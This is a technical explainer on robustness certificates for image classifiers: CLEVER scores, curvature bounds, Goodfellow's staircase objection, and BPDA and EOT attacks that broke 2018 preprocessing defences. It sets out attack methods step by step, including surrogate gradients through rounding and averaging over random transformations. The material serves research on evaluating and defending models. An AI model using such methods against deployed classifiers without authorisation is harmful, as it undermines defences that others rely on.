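Two of the three quantities in the formula, the margin and b, can be computed exactly from the network, but a requires a search of the ball. Writing out the Hessian is impractical for large images, since an ImageNet input of 150,528 values has a Hessian with about 23 billion entries. However, power iteration uses only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest and soon dominates, so the factor by which the vector grows at each step approaches the absolute value of that eigenvalue.

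Second-order CLEVER runs power iteration at randomly sampled points, fits the extreme-value distribution from the first-order method to the batch maxima, and uses the distribution's end-point as the curvature bound a. The sampling error therefore remains, and power iteration adds a smaller error. If power iteration stops early, it can only underestimate the eigenvalue, which makes the score too high.

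Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh activations, which classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They computed both scores from 100 batches of 200 samples.

| Rival class | CW distortion (l2) | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.310 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% |
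| Random | 0.264 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% |

All the averages lie between 14% and 26% of the average attack distortion. Weng and colleagues took the closeness of the two scores as a sign that they agree. They agree less well on individual images, where the higher score exceeded the lower by 44% to 77% on average. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the scores are valid, since both methods sample the ball at random and can miss the same small region.

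The second-order score did best against the runner-up class, which has the smallest margin. This fits the condition above, where a smaller m(x₀) allows more curvature. But the margin cannot fully explain this result, because the second-order score also won more often against the lowest-scoring class, which has the largest margin, than against a random one.

Weng and colleagues suggest that the second-order approximation is probably more accurate where it gives the higher score. That would follow if both scores were proved lower bounds, since the larger of two valid lower bounds is closer to the true value. But the scores are estimates, and underestimating a also raises the score, so the higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

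### Turning a curvature limit into a certificate

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the sampled value a with a proved bound K on the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Because K holds for every input, the certificate needs no ball and no cap at R. The paper also uses K differently, which can give a larger radius than the closed formula.

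They start from the definition of the robust radius in the l2 norm. Against one rival class, the task is to find the nearest point at which the two scores tie:

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to m(x) = 0.

This problem is hard because the margin of a network is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a tie that is not the nearest. Singla and Feizi turn to the dual problem, which replaces the constraint with a price η on the margin:

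d(η) = the minimum over all x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + η·m(x).

Let r be the distance to the nearest tie. The margin is zero at the nearest tie, so the expression equals ½r² there for any η. The minimum over all x, d(η), is therefore at most ½r², so √(2d(η)) is a valid certificate whenever d(η) is positive.

The argument requires the global minimum, though, and gradient descent on a non-convex function may stop at a higher local minimum. The curvature limit rules this out when η is small enough. The Hessian of the expression is I + ηH, where I is the identity. If all eigenvalues of H lie between −K and K, those of I + ηH are at least 1 − ηK, which is nonnegative when η is between 0 and 1/K. The expression is then convex, so any local minimum is global. The best certificate comes from the η in this range that maximizes d(η).

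The certificate is exact when the minimising point x satisfies m(x) = 0, because x is then a tie at the certified distance and the certificate rules out any closer one. For example, the margin m(x) = 1 − 2x − x² at x₀ = 0 has curvature 2 and a robust radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. If the analyst can prove only the curvature bound K = 4, the closed formula gives a radius of 0.366. Solving the dual problem with the same bound finds the tie at 0.414 and proves that it is the nearest, because the required multiplier, 0.146, is below the limit of 0.25.

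With K = 10, the limit on η falls to 0.1 and the search no longer reaches the tie. The dual value gives a certificate of 0.387. Singla and Feizi instead report the distance to the minimising point, which is 0.25 here. This distance is also a valid certificate, but it is smaller than the dual value and even than the closed formula's 0.290.

The published algorithm adjusts η by bisection up to 30 times and, for each value, takes at most 20 steps towards the minimum. The proof assumes an exact minimum, so the reported figures also depend on whether these steps converged.

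### Bounding the Hessian layer by layer

A certificate of this kind is only as good as K. Weight matrices are linear and contribute no curvature themselves, so all the curvature of a network comes from its activation functions. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer and bound each term by a product of three factors:

- the largest second derivative of the activation, which is about 0.10 for sigmoid, 0.25 for softplus and 0.77 for tanh
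- the square of a limit on how strongly the layer's inputs respond to changes in the image
- a limit on how strongly the margin responds to any single unit in the layer

The middle factor is squared because the slope of the inner function enters a second derivative twice. For a single tanh unit with margin 2·tanh(3x), the bound is 0.77 × 3² × 2, or about 13.9. In a deep network, the response limit is the product of the norms of all the earlier weight matrices, which usually overstates the true response. This product is then squared, so the bound loosens quickly with depth.

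On MNIST, the curvature bound K loosens quickly as layers are added. Singla and Feizi compared K with the largest curvature they observed at test images, using adversarially trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. With two layers, counting the output layer, the observed curvature was about 7 and K was 72. With three layers the figures were 19 and 3,295, and with four they were 87 and 343,582. The true maximum may be higher than the observed value, so K may be less loose than these figures suggest, but a factor of almost 4,000 makes the four-layer certificate nearly worthless.

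### Training for low curvature

K is a differentiable function of the weights, so it can serve as a penalty during training. Singla and Feizi add γK to the usual loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the network flatter and the bound tighter. With γ = 0.01, the observed curvature of the four-layer network fell from 87 to 1.7, and K fell from 343,582 to 10.2.

The full method, curvature-based robust training (CRT), combines the penalty with adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. The perturbations come from solving a second dual problem. The table gives results for sigmoid networks on MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above a set threshold, here 0.5 in the l2 norm. CROWN, an earlier method, computes certificates by bounding each activation with simple functions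 and passing these bounds through the network.

| Layers | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Average certificate, curvature | Average certificate, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | penalty only | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 2 | CRT | 98.57% | 95.59% | 1.547 | 0.431 |
| 3 | standard | 98.37% | 0% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | penalty only | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
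| 3 | CRT | 98.23% | 94.99% | 1.241 | 0.396 |
| 4 | standard | 98.39% | 0% | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 4 | penalty only | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 | 0.406 |
| 4 | CRT | 97.83% | 93.41% | 1.062 | 0.403 |

Without the penalty, CROWN does far better than the curvature method on the deeper networks. The certified accuracies of zero for standard training reflect a loose bound more than a fragile network. The standard three-layer network kept 85.19% accuracy under an attack limited to the same radius, but the curvature method certified no images.

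At the larger radius of 1.58, CRT with softplus activations certified 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% of test images for networks with two, three and four layers. The best competing methods, which trained networks on propagated bounds, certified about 45% at each depth and had lower ordinary accuracy. Deeper networks needed a stronger penalty. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.07 increased the share of images certified for the four-layer network from 6.25% to 53.19% but reduced its ordinary accuracy from 97.80% to 95.60%.

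The penalty also makes exact certificates more common. In sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers, the method found a provably closest tie for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST test images, compared with 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% without the penalty.

All these results use certificates that Singla and Feizi computed against the runner-up class only, whereas a full certificate takes the smallest value over all nine rival classes. The runner-up is usually the nearest. For the two-layer CRT network, the average certificate was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring class. But another class could still be closer for some images, so the certified accuracies could be somewhat too high as guarantees against every change of class.

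The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. Fully connected networks classify these photographs poorly, and the penalised two-layer network had 45.42% accuracy and 26.50% certified accuracy.

Networks can also be trained for low curvature without certifying their robustness. Mustafa and colleagues penalise the Hessian norm at each training image, assuming it is close to the largest value nearby, and test the networks with attacks. On MNIST, their penalty outperformed a penalty on the gradient alone only for perturbations with a norm above 4.0. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it outperformed the gradient penalty but did worse than adversarial training for perturbations with a norm up to 4.0.

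*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training worked best when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and that robustness fell on either side of this range. Sigmoid, softplus and tanh are all far below that range, so the activations that keep a proved bound small may not be the ones that resist attacks best.

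### Composing bounds for larger networks

Singla and Feizi's bound covers networks that alternate weight matrices and activations. In principle a convolution can be written as a very large matrix, but the computation becomes prohibitive. Entesari and colleagues give a rule for any two smooth functions in sequence. If u comes first and v second, and curv stands for the largest rate at which a function's derivative can change, then in the l2 norm

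curv(v(u(x))) ≤ Lip(v)·curv(u) + curv(v)·Lip(u)²,

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant. The first term covers bending in u, which v can magnify, and the second covers bending in v. Applying the rule one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network, including networks with convolutions and skip connections. Entesari and colleagues also use a tighter method for the Lipschitz constants than multiplying the norms of the layers.

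Two further changes extend the method. The first requires only that the gradient change at a limited rate, so the method covers activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which in its usual form has a kink in its slope at zero and no second derivative there. The second allows one of the two points being compared to be fixed at x₀, since the certificate depends only on how much the gradient can differ from its value there. For example, the slope of tanh reaches 1 at zero, but its average slope between the point 2 and any other point is below 0.582.

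Once they have the curvature limit, Entesari and colleagues compute the certificate with the closed formula, which avoids the numerical search. They call the certificate "first-order" because it uses the first derivative at the input. Weng and colleagues call the same kind of bound "second-order" because its error term contains the second derivative.

The CIFAR-10 experiments penalise the curvature bound during training. They compare the method with CRM, which trains for large margins relative to the Lipschitz constant, and SLL, which builds networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

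| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional + 2 dense layers, 0.7 million parameters | standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| same | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| same | curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 dense layers, 4 million parameters | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
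| same | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz network, 1 million parameters | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| same | SLL + curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty gave the highest certified accuracy for every network and radius, but it lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy by almost 19 percentage points compared with standard training.

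The same Taylor argument also gives an upper bound on the robust radius. Moving a distance r against the gradient lowers the margin to at most m(x₀) − br + ½ar². If this expression reaches zero, an adversarial example exists within (b − √(b² − 2a·m(x₀)))/a of the input. With a margin of 1, b = 2 and a = 1, the robust radius lies between 0.449 and 0.586. With the same margin and b but a = 4, the number under the root is negative and the method gives no upper bound.

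Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. For one six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, they certified 47.16% of images at a radius of 0.14, and the attack certificates showed that no method could certify more than 49.74%. An ordinary gradient-based attack gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46%, since an image that can be successfully attacked within that radius can't be certified.

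*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) extends this approach by one derivative, using the exact Hessian at the input and a proved limit on how fast the Hessian can change. The uncertain term then grows with the cube of the distance from the input, so it is very small nearby. In the example with a margin of 1 and b = 2, suppose the curvature is 1 at the input and can rise by at most 6 per unit of distance, so that it could reach 4 at a distance of 0.5. The certified radius then increases from 0.366 to about 0.419. The method computes the Lipschitz, curvature and cubic bounds together and keeps the best.

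The new bound has so far been tested only at small scale. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh units, using a procedure that splits the input region until the bounds are tight enough. Replacing a bound based on the gradient and curvature with the new one cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to about 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance ten times stricter, the number of pieces fell from 1.61 million to 435,000, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds.

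### Why the proof stops at the preprocessor

None of these bounds applies to a pipeline f(h(x)) in which h rounds its input. Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the composition rule gives no finite limit on the pipeline's curvature. Differentiating the pipeline twice in software does not help either, because both the gradient and the Hessian come out as zero.

Even when the bounds are rigorous, they therefore apply only to f. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* describes a similar limit within a network. A curvature certificate for the network's internal features extends to its inputs only with a proved Lipschitz bound on the part that computes those features.

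When the rounding is fine, a certificate for f still gives a crude certificate for the pipeline. Rounding to levels spaced t apart moves each value by at most t/2, so if two images with d values are r apart in the l2 norm, their rounded versions are at most r + t√d apart. Subtracting t√d from the radius certified for f at the rounded image h(x₀) therefore gives a valid radius for the pipeline at x₀.

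For MNIST, √d is 28, so rounding to 256 levels subtracts only 0.11 from a certificate of 1.5. Rounding to eight levels subtracts 4, more than double the largest average certificate against the runner-up in Singla and Feizi's table above. This argument doesn't use curvature and works for any l2 certificate of f.

One could also combine the curvature estimate with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for the missing one. Weng and colleagues introduced second-order CLEVER and a BPDA version of CLEVER in the same paper, but they used only first-order scores in the BPDA experiment. With the identity function as the surrogate, a combined method would measure the Hessian of f at rounded sample points. It would still miss the jumps between those points, even if a proved K replaced the sampled a.

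Singla and Feizi prove a curvature bound that still holds when the preprocessor rounds its input, though it applies to a different classifier. Let g be 1 wherever a two-class classifier chooses the first class and 0 elsewhere, and average g over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input. The Hessian of this average has all its eigenvalues between −1/σ² and 1/σ². The proof differentiates only the density of the noise, so g can have any number of discontinuities and can include the preprocessor.

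## The staircase function that makes a fragile model look robust

In April 2018, three months after CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that a simple rounding step could push the score far above the robust radius. Take a network f that is easy to fool and put a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c.

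Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number, and c is the number of steps per unit interval. With c = 255, the output has the precision of an ordinary 8-bit image, so f(h(x)) classifies images almost exactly as f does.

The probability that a random point lands exactly on a jump is zero, so all of CLEVER's sampled gradients are zero. CLEVER therefore gives a fragile network the highest score its settings allow, R.

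The one-pixel classifier with margin 5.6 − 8z and x₀ = 0.45 has a robust radius of 0.25 on its own. With the 255-step staircase in front of it, the prediction changes just above 178/255, so the radius is 0.248. CLEVER with its usual R = 5 gives a score of 5, which is about twenty times too high and larger than the pixel's whole range.

The example is even stronger than Goodfellow made it. Pixel values in an 8-bit image are multiples of 1/255, and this h leaves k/255 unchanged but rounds any slightly larger value up to (k + 1)/255. An attacker can therefore raise any chosen pixels by a full level with an arbitrarily small perturbation. Suppose f is linear in 150,528 pixel values, with a margin of 2 and a gradient of l2 norm 8 whose entries are equal in magnitude, half positive and half negative. Alone, f has an l2 radius of 0.25. Raising each pixel with a negative gradient by one level lowers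 the margin by about 6.1, so the pipeline has no positive robust radius at that image, even though its CLEVER score is still 5.

### Replacing the jumps with ramps

Goodfellow acknowledges that CLEVER's failure on the staircase does not contradict its theorem, because the theorem covers functions with a finite Lipschitz constant and the staircase has none. The failure does conflict with Weng and colleagues' presentation of the method as applicable to any neural network classifier.

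To make the example satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp. If the ramps fill a fraction w of each step, the new function has slope 1/w on the ramps and is flat elsewhere. It has a finite Lipschitz constant, and so does the pipeline if f has one. As w shrinks, the chance that any sample lands on a ramp approaches zero. So for any fixed number of samples, there is a function that satisfies the assumptions, but CLEVER still fails on it.

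Neither Goodfellow nor Weng and colleagues worked out how narrow the ramps must be to defeat CLEVER at its published settings. The following calculation is not from either paper. In an l2 ball of radius 5 around an ImageNet image, a random sample typically shifts each pixel value by about three steps of 1/255, so the value's position within its step is close to random. It misses the ramps with probability 1 − w. The gradient is zero only if all d values miss, so N samples all return zero with probability

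(1 − w)^(Nd).

With N = 512,000 and d = 150,528, the exponent is about 77 billion. For an even chance that every gradient is zero, w must be about 9 × 10⁻¹². Each ramp would then be 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide, whereas neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. 64-bit numbers could represent such a ramp, but neural networks rarely use them.

Wider ramps have the opposite effect. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as a step. About 30,000 of the 150,528 values in each sample lie on ramps, where the gradient is five times as large as for f alone, and the rest contribute nothing. A fifth of the squared components grow by a factor of 25, so the typical l2 norm grows by √5, or about 2.2, and the score falls by the same factor. For l∞ perturbations, which use the l1 norm of the gradient, the typical norm hardly changes. The chance that a sampled image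 avoids every ramp is 0.8 to the power of 150,528, which is effectively zero.

| Fraction of each step on a ramp | Values on ramps per sample | CLEVER's l2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5, as in Goodfellow's illustration | 30,000 | about 2.2 times lower than for f alone |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the spacing of 32-bit numbers | 2.3 | hundreds of times lower |
| 9 × 10⁻¹² | about one in a million | 5 in half of all runs, almost zero in the rest |
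| 0, the exact staircase | 0 | 5 |

In the third row, a single hit is enough to ruin the disguise, because the slope on so narrow a ramp is enormous.

The repaired example is mathematically valid, but in 32-bit software its ramps would become jumps again. The exact staircase needs no such tuning and hides the gradient for any number of samples in any dimension. Bit-depth reduction, which people use in practice, is a staircase of this kind.

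### Every computed function is a staircase

Goodfellow's next argument applies even without a preprocessor. A computer stores each number in a finite number of bits, so the output of any program can change only in jumps. Suppose a program computes the margin 10 + x with 32-bit floating-point numbers, for x near 0.4. Neighbouring inputs are 2⁻²⁵ apart, but neighbouring values near 10 are 2⁻²⁰ apart, so the computed margin stays constant for about 32 inputs in a row and then jumps. Goodfellow concludes that every function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, and therefore that CLEVER can never satisfy the conditions of its theorem in practice.

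A program accepts only finitely many inputs, so any function it computes has a largest rate of change. In this example that rate is 32, but backpropagation returns 1, the slope of the formula. The theorem would cover the computed function only if it used 32, and sampling gradients cannot produce that value.

### Failure without warning

CLEVER also cannot detect when it does not apply. Goodfellow accepts that users who know why the gradient has disappeared may be able to fix the problem, for instance by removing the staircase, and then get a reasonable estimate. But numerical errors are harder to anticipate or notice. Users cannot tell from a high score alone whether the network is robust or the software has lost the gradient.

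Goodfellow's example is saturation. A sigmoid unit squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and near either end its slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a three-layer network with a penalty that pushed its hidden sigmoid units towards those ends. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, the network kept 96.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% without the penalty. For 97.9% of the images, every element of the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack left them unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradients with less steep sigmoids and tested the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%.

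A user who inspected the samples would probably notice that all 500 batch maxima were zero. A partial loss of gradient is more dangerous. If a network has two branches and the steeper one saturates, the sampled norms still vary and the extreme-value fit may look normal, but the score reflects only the gentler branch.

Not all gradient masking inflates CLEVER, however. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM, but none under a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Its loss rose sharply near each image and then fell, so the gradient was large but pointed in a useless direction. CLEVER uses the gradient's size, not its direction, so this steepness would lower the score if its samples reached it. Goodfellow's objection applies to masking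 that makes gradients vanish.

### The reply from CLEVER's authors

Weng and colleagues replied formally in October 2018, in the paper that introduced second-order CLEVER. On saturation, they say that CLEVER always uses the logits, the raw class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. This avoids a common numerical failure, which *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents in networks that recognise filled-in bubbles on ballots. For one image, a network gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic the probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the usual training loss was exactly zero. Another version of this network, trained on simpler images, kept 100% accuracy under an attack based on that loss, even when the attack could set every pixel to any value. The attack reduced accuracy to zero when it used a loss based on the difference between the logits,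 which is the margin CLEVER also uses.

The original CLEVER experiments support the same point. They included defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's probabilities and tends to saturate the softmax. On CIFAR-10, with the lowest-scoring class as the target, distillation raised the average l2 score from 0.156 to 0.347. Despite the saturated softmax, the score stayed below its cap and well below the average Carlini–Wagner distortion of 2.065.

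But logits do not help when the saturated units are inside the network, because the gradient of a logit must pass through those units too. Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network had this problem. In their ReLU network, the softmax saturated instead, so using logits would have helped.

Weng and colleagues also argue that CLEVER is likely to escape regions where the gradient is masked, because it evaluates gradients at many randomly perturbed images. This works when the masking is confined to the neighbourhood of each image, but not against a staircase, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, or against units that stay saturated throughout the ball.

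Their main answer is that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know that the pipeline contains a staircase and can handle it with BPDA. The project's code page, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, dates BPDA support to 6 August 2018. A command-line option lets the user select bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression or PNG compression.

This solves the problem of the missing gradient in the staircase example. The two sides hardly disagree on that point, since Goodfellow had already said that an informed user might repair the estimate. But the user has to know what to declare. Goodfellow notes that the staircase could be anywhere in a model, and an option for input transformations does not check hidden layers for one.

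The repaired score may also describe the wrong system. In the linear example above, ignoring the staircase when computing gradients recovers the gradient of f and gives a score of about 0.25. This score is correct for f, but an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the pipeline's prediction.

According to the code page, the argument about digital computers is "incorrect" because software such as TensorFlow computes gradients by automatic differentiation. According to the formal reply, Goodfellow's concern belongs to the black-box setting, where an attacker estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. But Goodfellow never mentions that method in his paper, and the staircase function makes a fragile model look robust under automatic differentiation too.

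The reply is still right about ordinary rounding. Automatic differentiation applies the known derivative of each operation instead of comparing rounded outputs, so finite precision alone does not make every gradient zero, as CLEVER's published scores confirm. But Goodfellow claimed that the theorem's conditions fail, and better gradients do not restore them. Those gradients describe the ideal function, while the deployed program computes a rounded version, and attackers can sometimes exploit the difference. Weng and colleagues also qualify their assurance with "unless backpropagation fails". The objection about silent failures concerns that case, and the reply offers no test for it.

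Later work supplies some tests from outside CLEVER. Gomes collects warning signs, such as an attack that works better without gradients, or accuracy that stays high when the attacker can change the image without limit. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtering, reports the size of the gradients. It also compares the slope they predict with the slope measured between two nearby points, in ten random directions per image. Without BPDA, this comparison should expose a staircase, because the predicted slope is zero while the output changes. It can still miss a problem that lies between the tested points.

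None of these answers meets the objection in Goodfellow's abstract that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A certificate needs an upper limit on L, which cannot be proved from a finite sample of gradients. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, makes the same point about simulation experiments, where incomplete sampling can give only a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant. Keslin sets out to prove that this bound approaches the true constant as more points are sampled. Accepting a lower confidence level makes the bound more likely to exceed the true constant but does not guarantee that it will.

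Weng and colleagues conclude that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns. That conclusion is too broad, because BPDA and logits fix only particular ways of losing the gradient. Even when every gradient is correct, the largest sampled value is not proven to be the true maximum. People who use CLEVER can easily miss this distinction. Nicolae and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound, but then say its construction ensures that no perturbation smaller than the score produces the target class. CLEVER does not provide that guarantee, which would require computing the score with the exact L and capping it at R.

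## BPDA: substituting a usable gradient for a missing one

A staircase function in front of a network leaves both attackers and CLEVER without a usable gradient. By early 2018, several published defences benefited from this, some by design, and their designers reported high accuracy against gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues wanted to know whether these defences were robust or only hard to differentiate. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the prediction with the real preprocessor and the gradient with a differentiable surrogate. BPDA is an attack, so it does not certify that a pipeline is robust.

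### One step with the identity as surrogate

By the chain rule, the gradient of f(h(x)) is the gradient of f at h(x) multiplied by the derivative of h, which is zero when h rounds. But bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression return an image close to the one they receive. Over distances longer than one rounding step, their output rises about as fast as their input, so a slope of 1 describes them better than the 0 that the software returns. The simplest form of BPDA uses that slope:

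gradient of f(h(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point h(x).

The surrogate here is the identity function. Researchers who train networks with hard thresholds know the same trick as the straight-through estimator.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and h reduces each to 2 bits, so the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and the thresholds are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Let the margin of f at (z₁, z₂) be 0.8 − 2z₁z₂, and let x₀ = (0.45, 0.60). One step of the attack goes as follows:

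1. Run the real preprocessor. It returns (1/3, 2/3), where the margin is 0.356.
2. Compute the gradient of f at that point, which is (−2z₂, −2z₁) = (−1.33, −0.67). The pipeline's true gradient is (0, 0).
3. Both entries are negative, so brighten both pixels, here by 0.06. The new image is (0.51, 0.66).
4. Run the real pipeline on the new image. It rounds to (2/3, 2/3), where the margin is −0.089, so the prediction has changed.

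The attack distortion is 0.06 in the l∞ norm, just above the pipeline's robust radius of 0.05. With steps of 0.02, the first two would have reached 0.47 and 0.49, which still round to 1/3. But the gradient would have stayed the same, so the third step would have crossed the threshold. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, which they attribute to each step being inexact.

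### Why the real preprocessor stays in the forward pass

In the example, the simpler method of deleting h, attacking f alone and feeding the result to the pipeline goes wrong in two ways. At (0.51, 0.66) the pipeline already fails, but the margin of f alone is still 0.127, so the attacker would keep going and report too large a distortion. At (0.49, 0.83) the margin of f alone is −0.013, so the attacker would stop, but the preprocessor rounds that image back to its starting point, (1/3, 2/3), and the pipeline's output doesn't change.

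When the forward pass uses h, the attacker computes the gradient at the image the network receives and tests success on the deployed system. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the surrogate in both the forward and backward passes. This made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

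Testing on the real pipeline also makes the results trustworthy. The attack uses the surrogate only to search for perturbations, so any perturbation that changes the prediction of f(h(x)) is a real adversarial example, however crude the surrogate is.

### Choosing a surrogate

The identity function cannot replace a step whose output has a different shape from its input. In the general form of BPDA, the attacker picks any differentiable function that approximates the step and uses it only on the backward pass. The step can be anywhere in the network, including in a hidden layer, as long as the attacker knows it is there. The attacker can also use BPDA on a differentiable step whose gradient is useless.

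Thermometer encoding needs this general form. At each position k of the code, the surrogate replaces the jump at k/l with a ramp:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives back the code. (The paper prints "floor", but rounding down would give 0 almost everywhere.) For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the ramps at positions 1 to 6, which are switched on, have slope 1 and the others have slope 0. The pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the network's gradients at those six positions. Position 7, which switches on when the pixel passes 0.7, contributes nothing. Although the surrogate therefore carries no information about the next change in the code as the pixel brightens, it was good enough to break the defence.

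For JPEG, Athalye and colleagues used the identity for the whole procedure. In some of their attacks in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a finer version, keeping every step of JPEG and applying the identity only to the rounding. The two versions differ less than they appear to, because without the rounding the decoder undoes the encoder's colour conversion, cosine transform and division, so most of the slopes cancel. The main remaining difference is the colour subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness and so spreads part of the gradient over neighbouring pixels.

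### Preprocessors that draw at random

Some defences apply a new random transformation each time they process an image. An attacker who follows the gradient for one transformation may find a perturbation that works only for that one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the attack objective averaged over the random transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages them. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attacker uses a surrogate to compute each gradient before averaging.

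Attacking Guo and colleagues' two strongest preprocessors required this combination. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with a smoothing procedure, and the other rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images.

A random defence can look strong if the attack samples too few of its random transformations. One of the 2018 defences resized each ImageNet image at random and padded it with a randomly positioned border. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to zero at an l∞ limit of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

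### The 2018 defences under attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all evaluated against white-box attackers. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. The table gives the remaining accuracy of the defences they attacked with BPDA.

| Defence | Data and limit on the perturbation | Designers' attack | BPDA |
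|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, l∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest preprocessors | ImageNet, 1% of the image's l2 norm | over 60% | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l2 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

Thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable protection. Even at half the perturbation limit, accuracy fell to 1%. With adversarial training, accuracy was 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Its designers had trained it against their own, weaker attack. Their white-box attack reduced accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. This was already a sign that the white-box attack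 was weak, because an attacker who knows more about the network should do at least as well as one who knows less.

The identity surrogate defeated both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. These tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 network, and the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen target class, which is harder than causing any error. The attack reached the target every time, even against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' five preprocessors. Complex, non-differentiable preprocessing therefore did not stop an informed attacker, although Guo and colleagues had hoped it would.

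BPDA only partly defeats Defense-GAN, which searches for the most similar image that a generative network can produce and classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would return unchanged. They succeeded every time, with 1.46 times the average distortion needed without the defence. But the real search is imperfect, and it changed these images slightly, which often made them harmless. A BPDA attack on the real system succeeded only 45% of the time. The attack may have failed on the other 55% because the search is imprecise, and the experiment does not show that a better attack would also fail.

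### When the surrogate misleads

BPDA can miss an adversarial example right next to the input. Suppose the input is a single pixel, x₀ = 0.45, the preprocessor rounds it to 1 bit, and the margin of f is 1 + z − 3z², where z is the rounded value. The preprocessor maps x₀ to 0, where the margin and its slope are both 1. BPDA therefore darkens the pixel to lower the margin, which has no effect because everything below 0.5 rounds to 0. Brightening the pixel to 0.51 would change the rounded value to 1, where the margin is −1. The robust radius is 0.05, but BPDA fails from this starting point however large a perturbation it is allowed.

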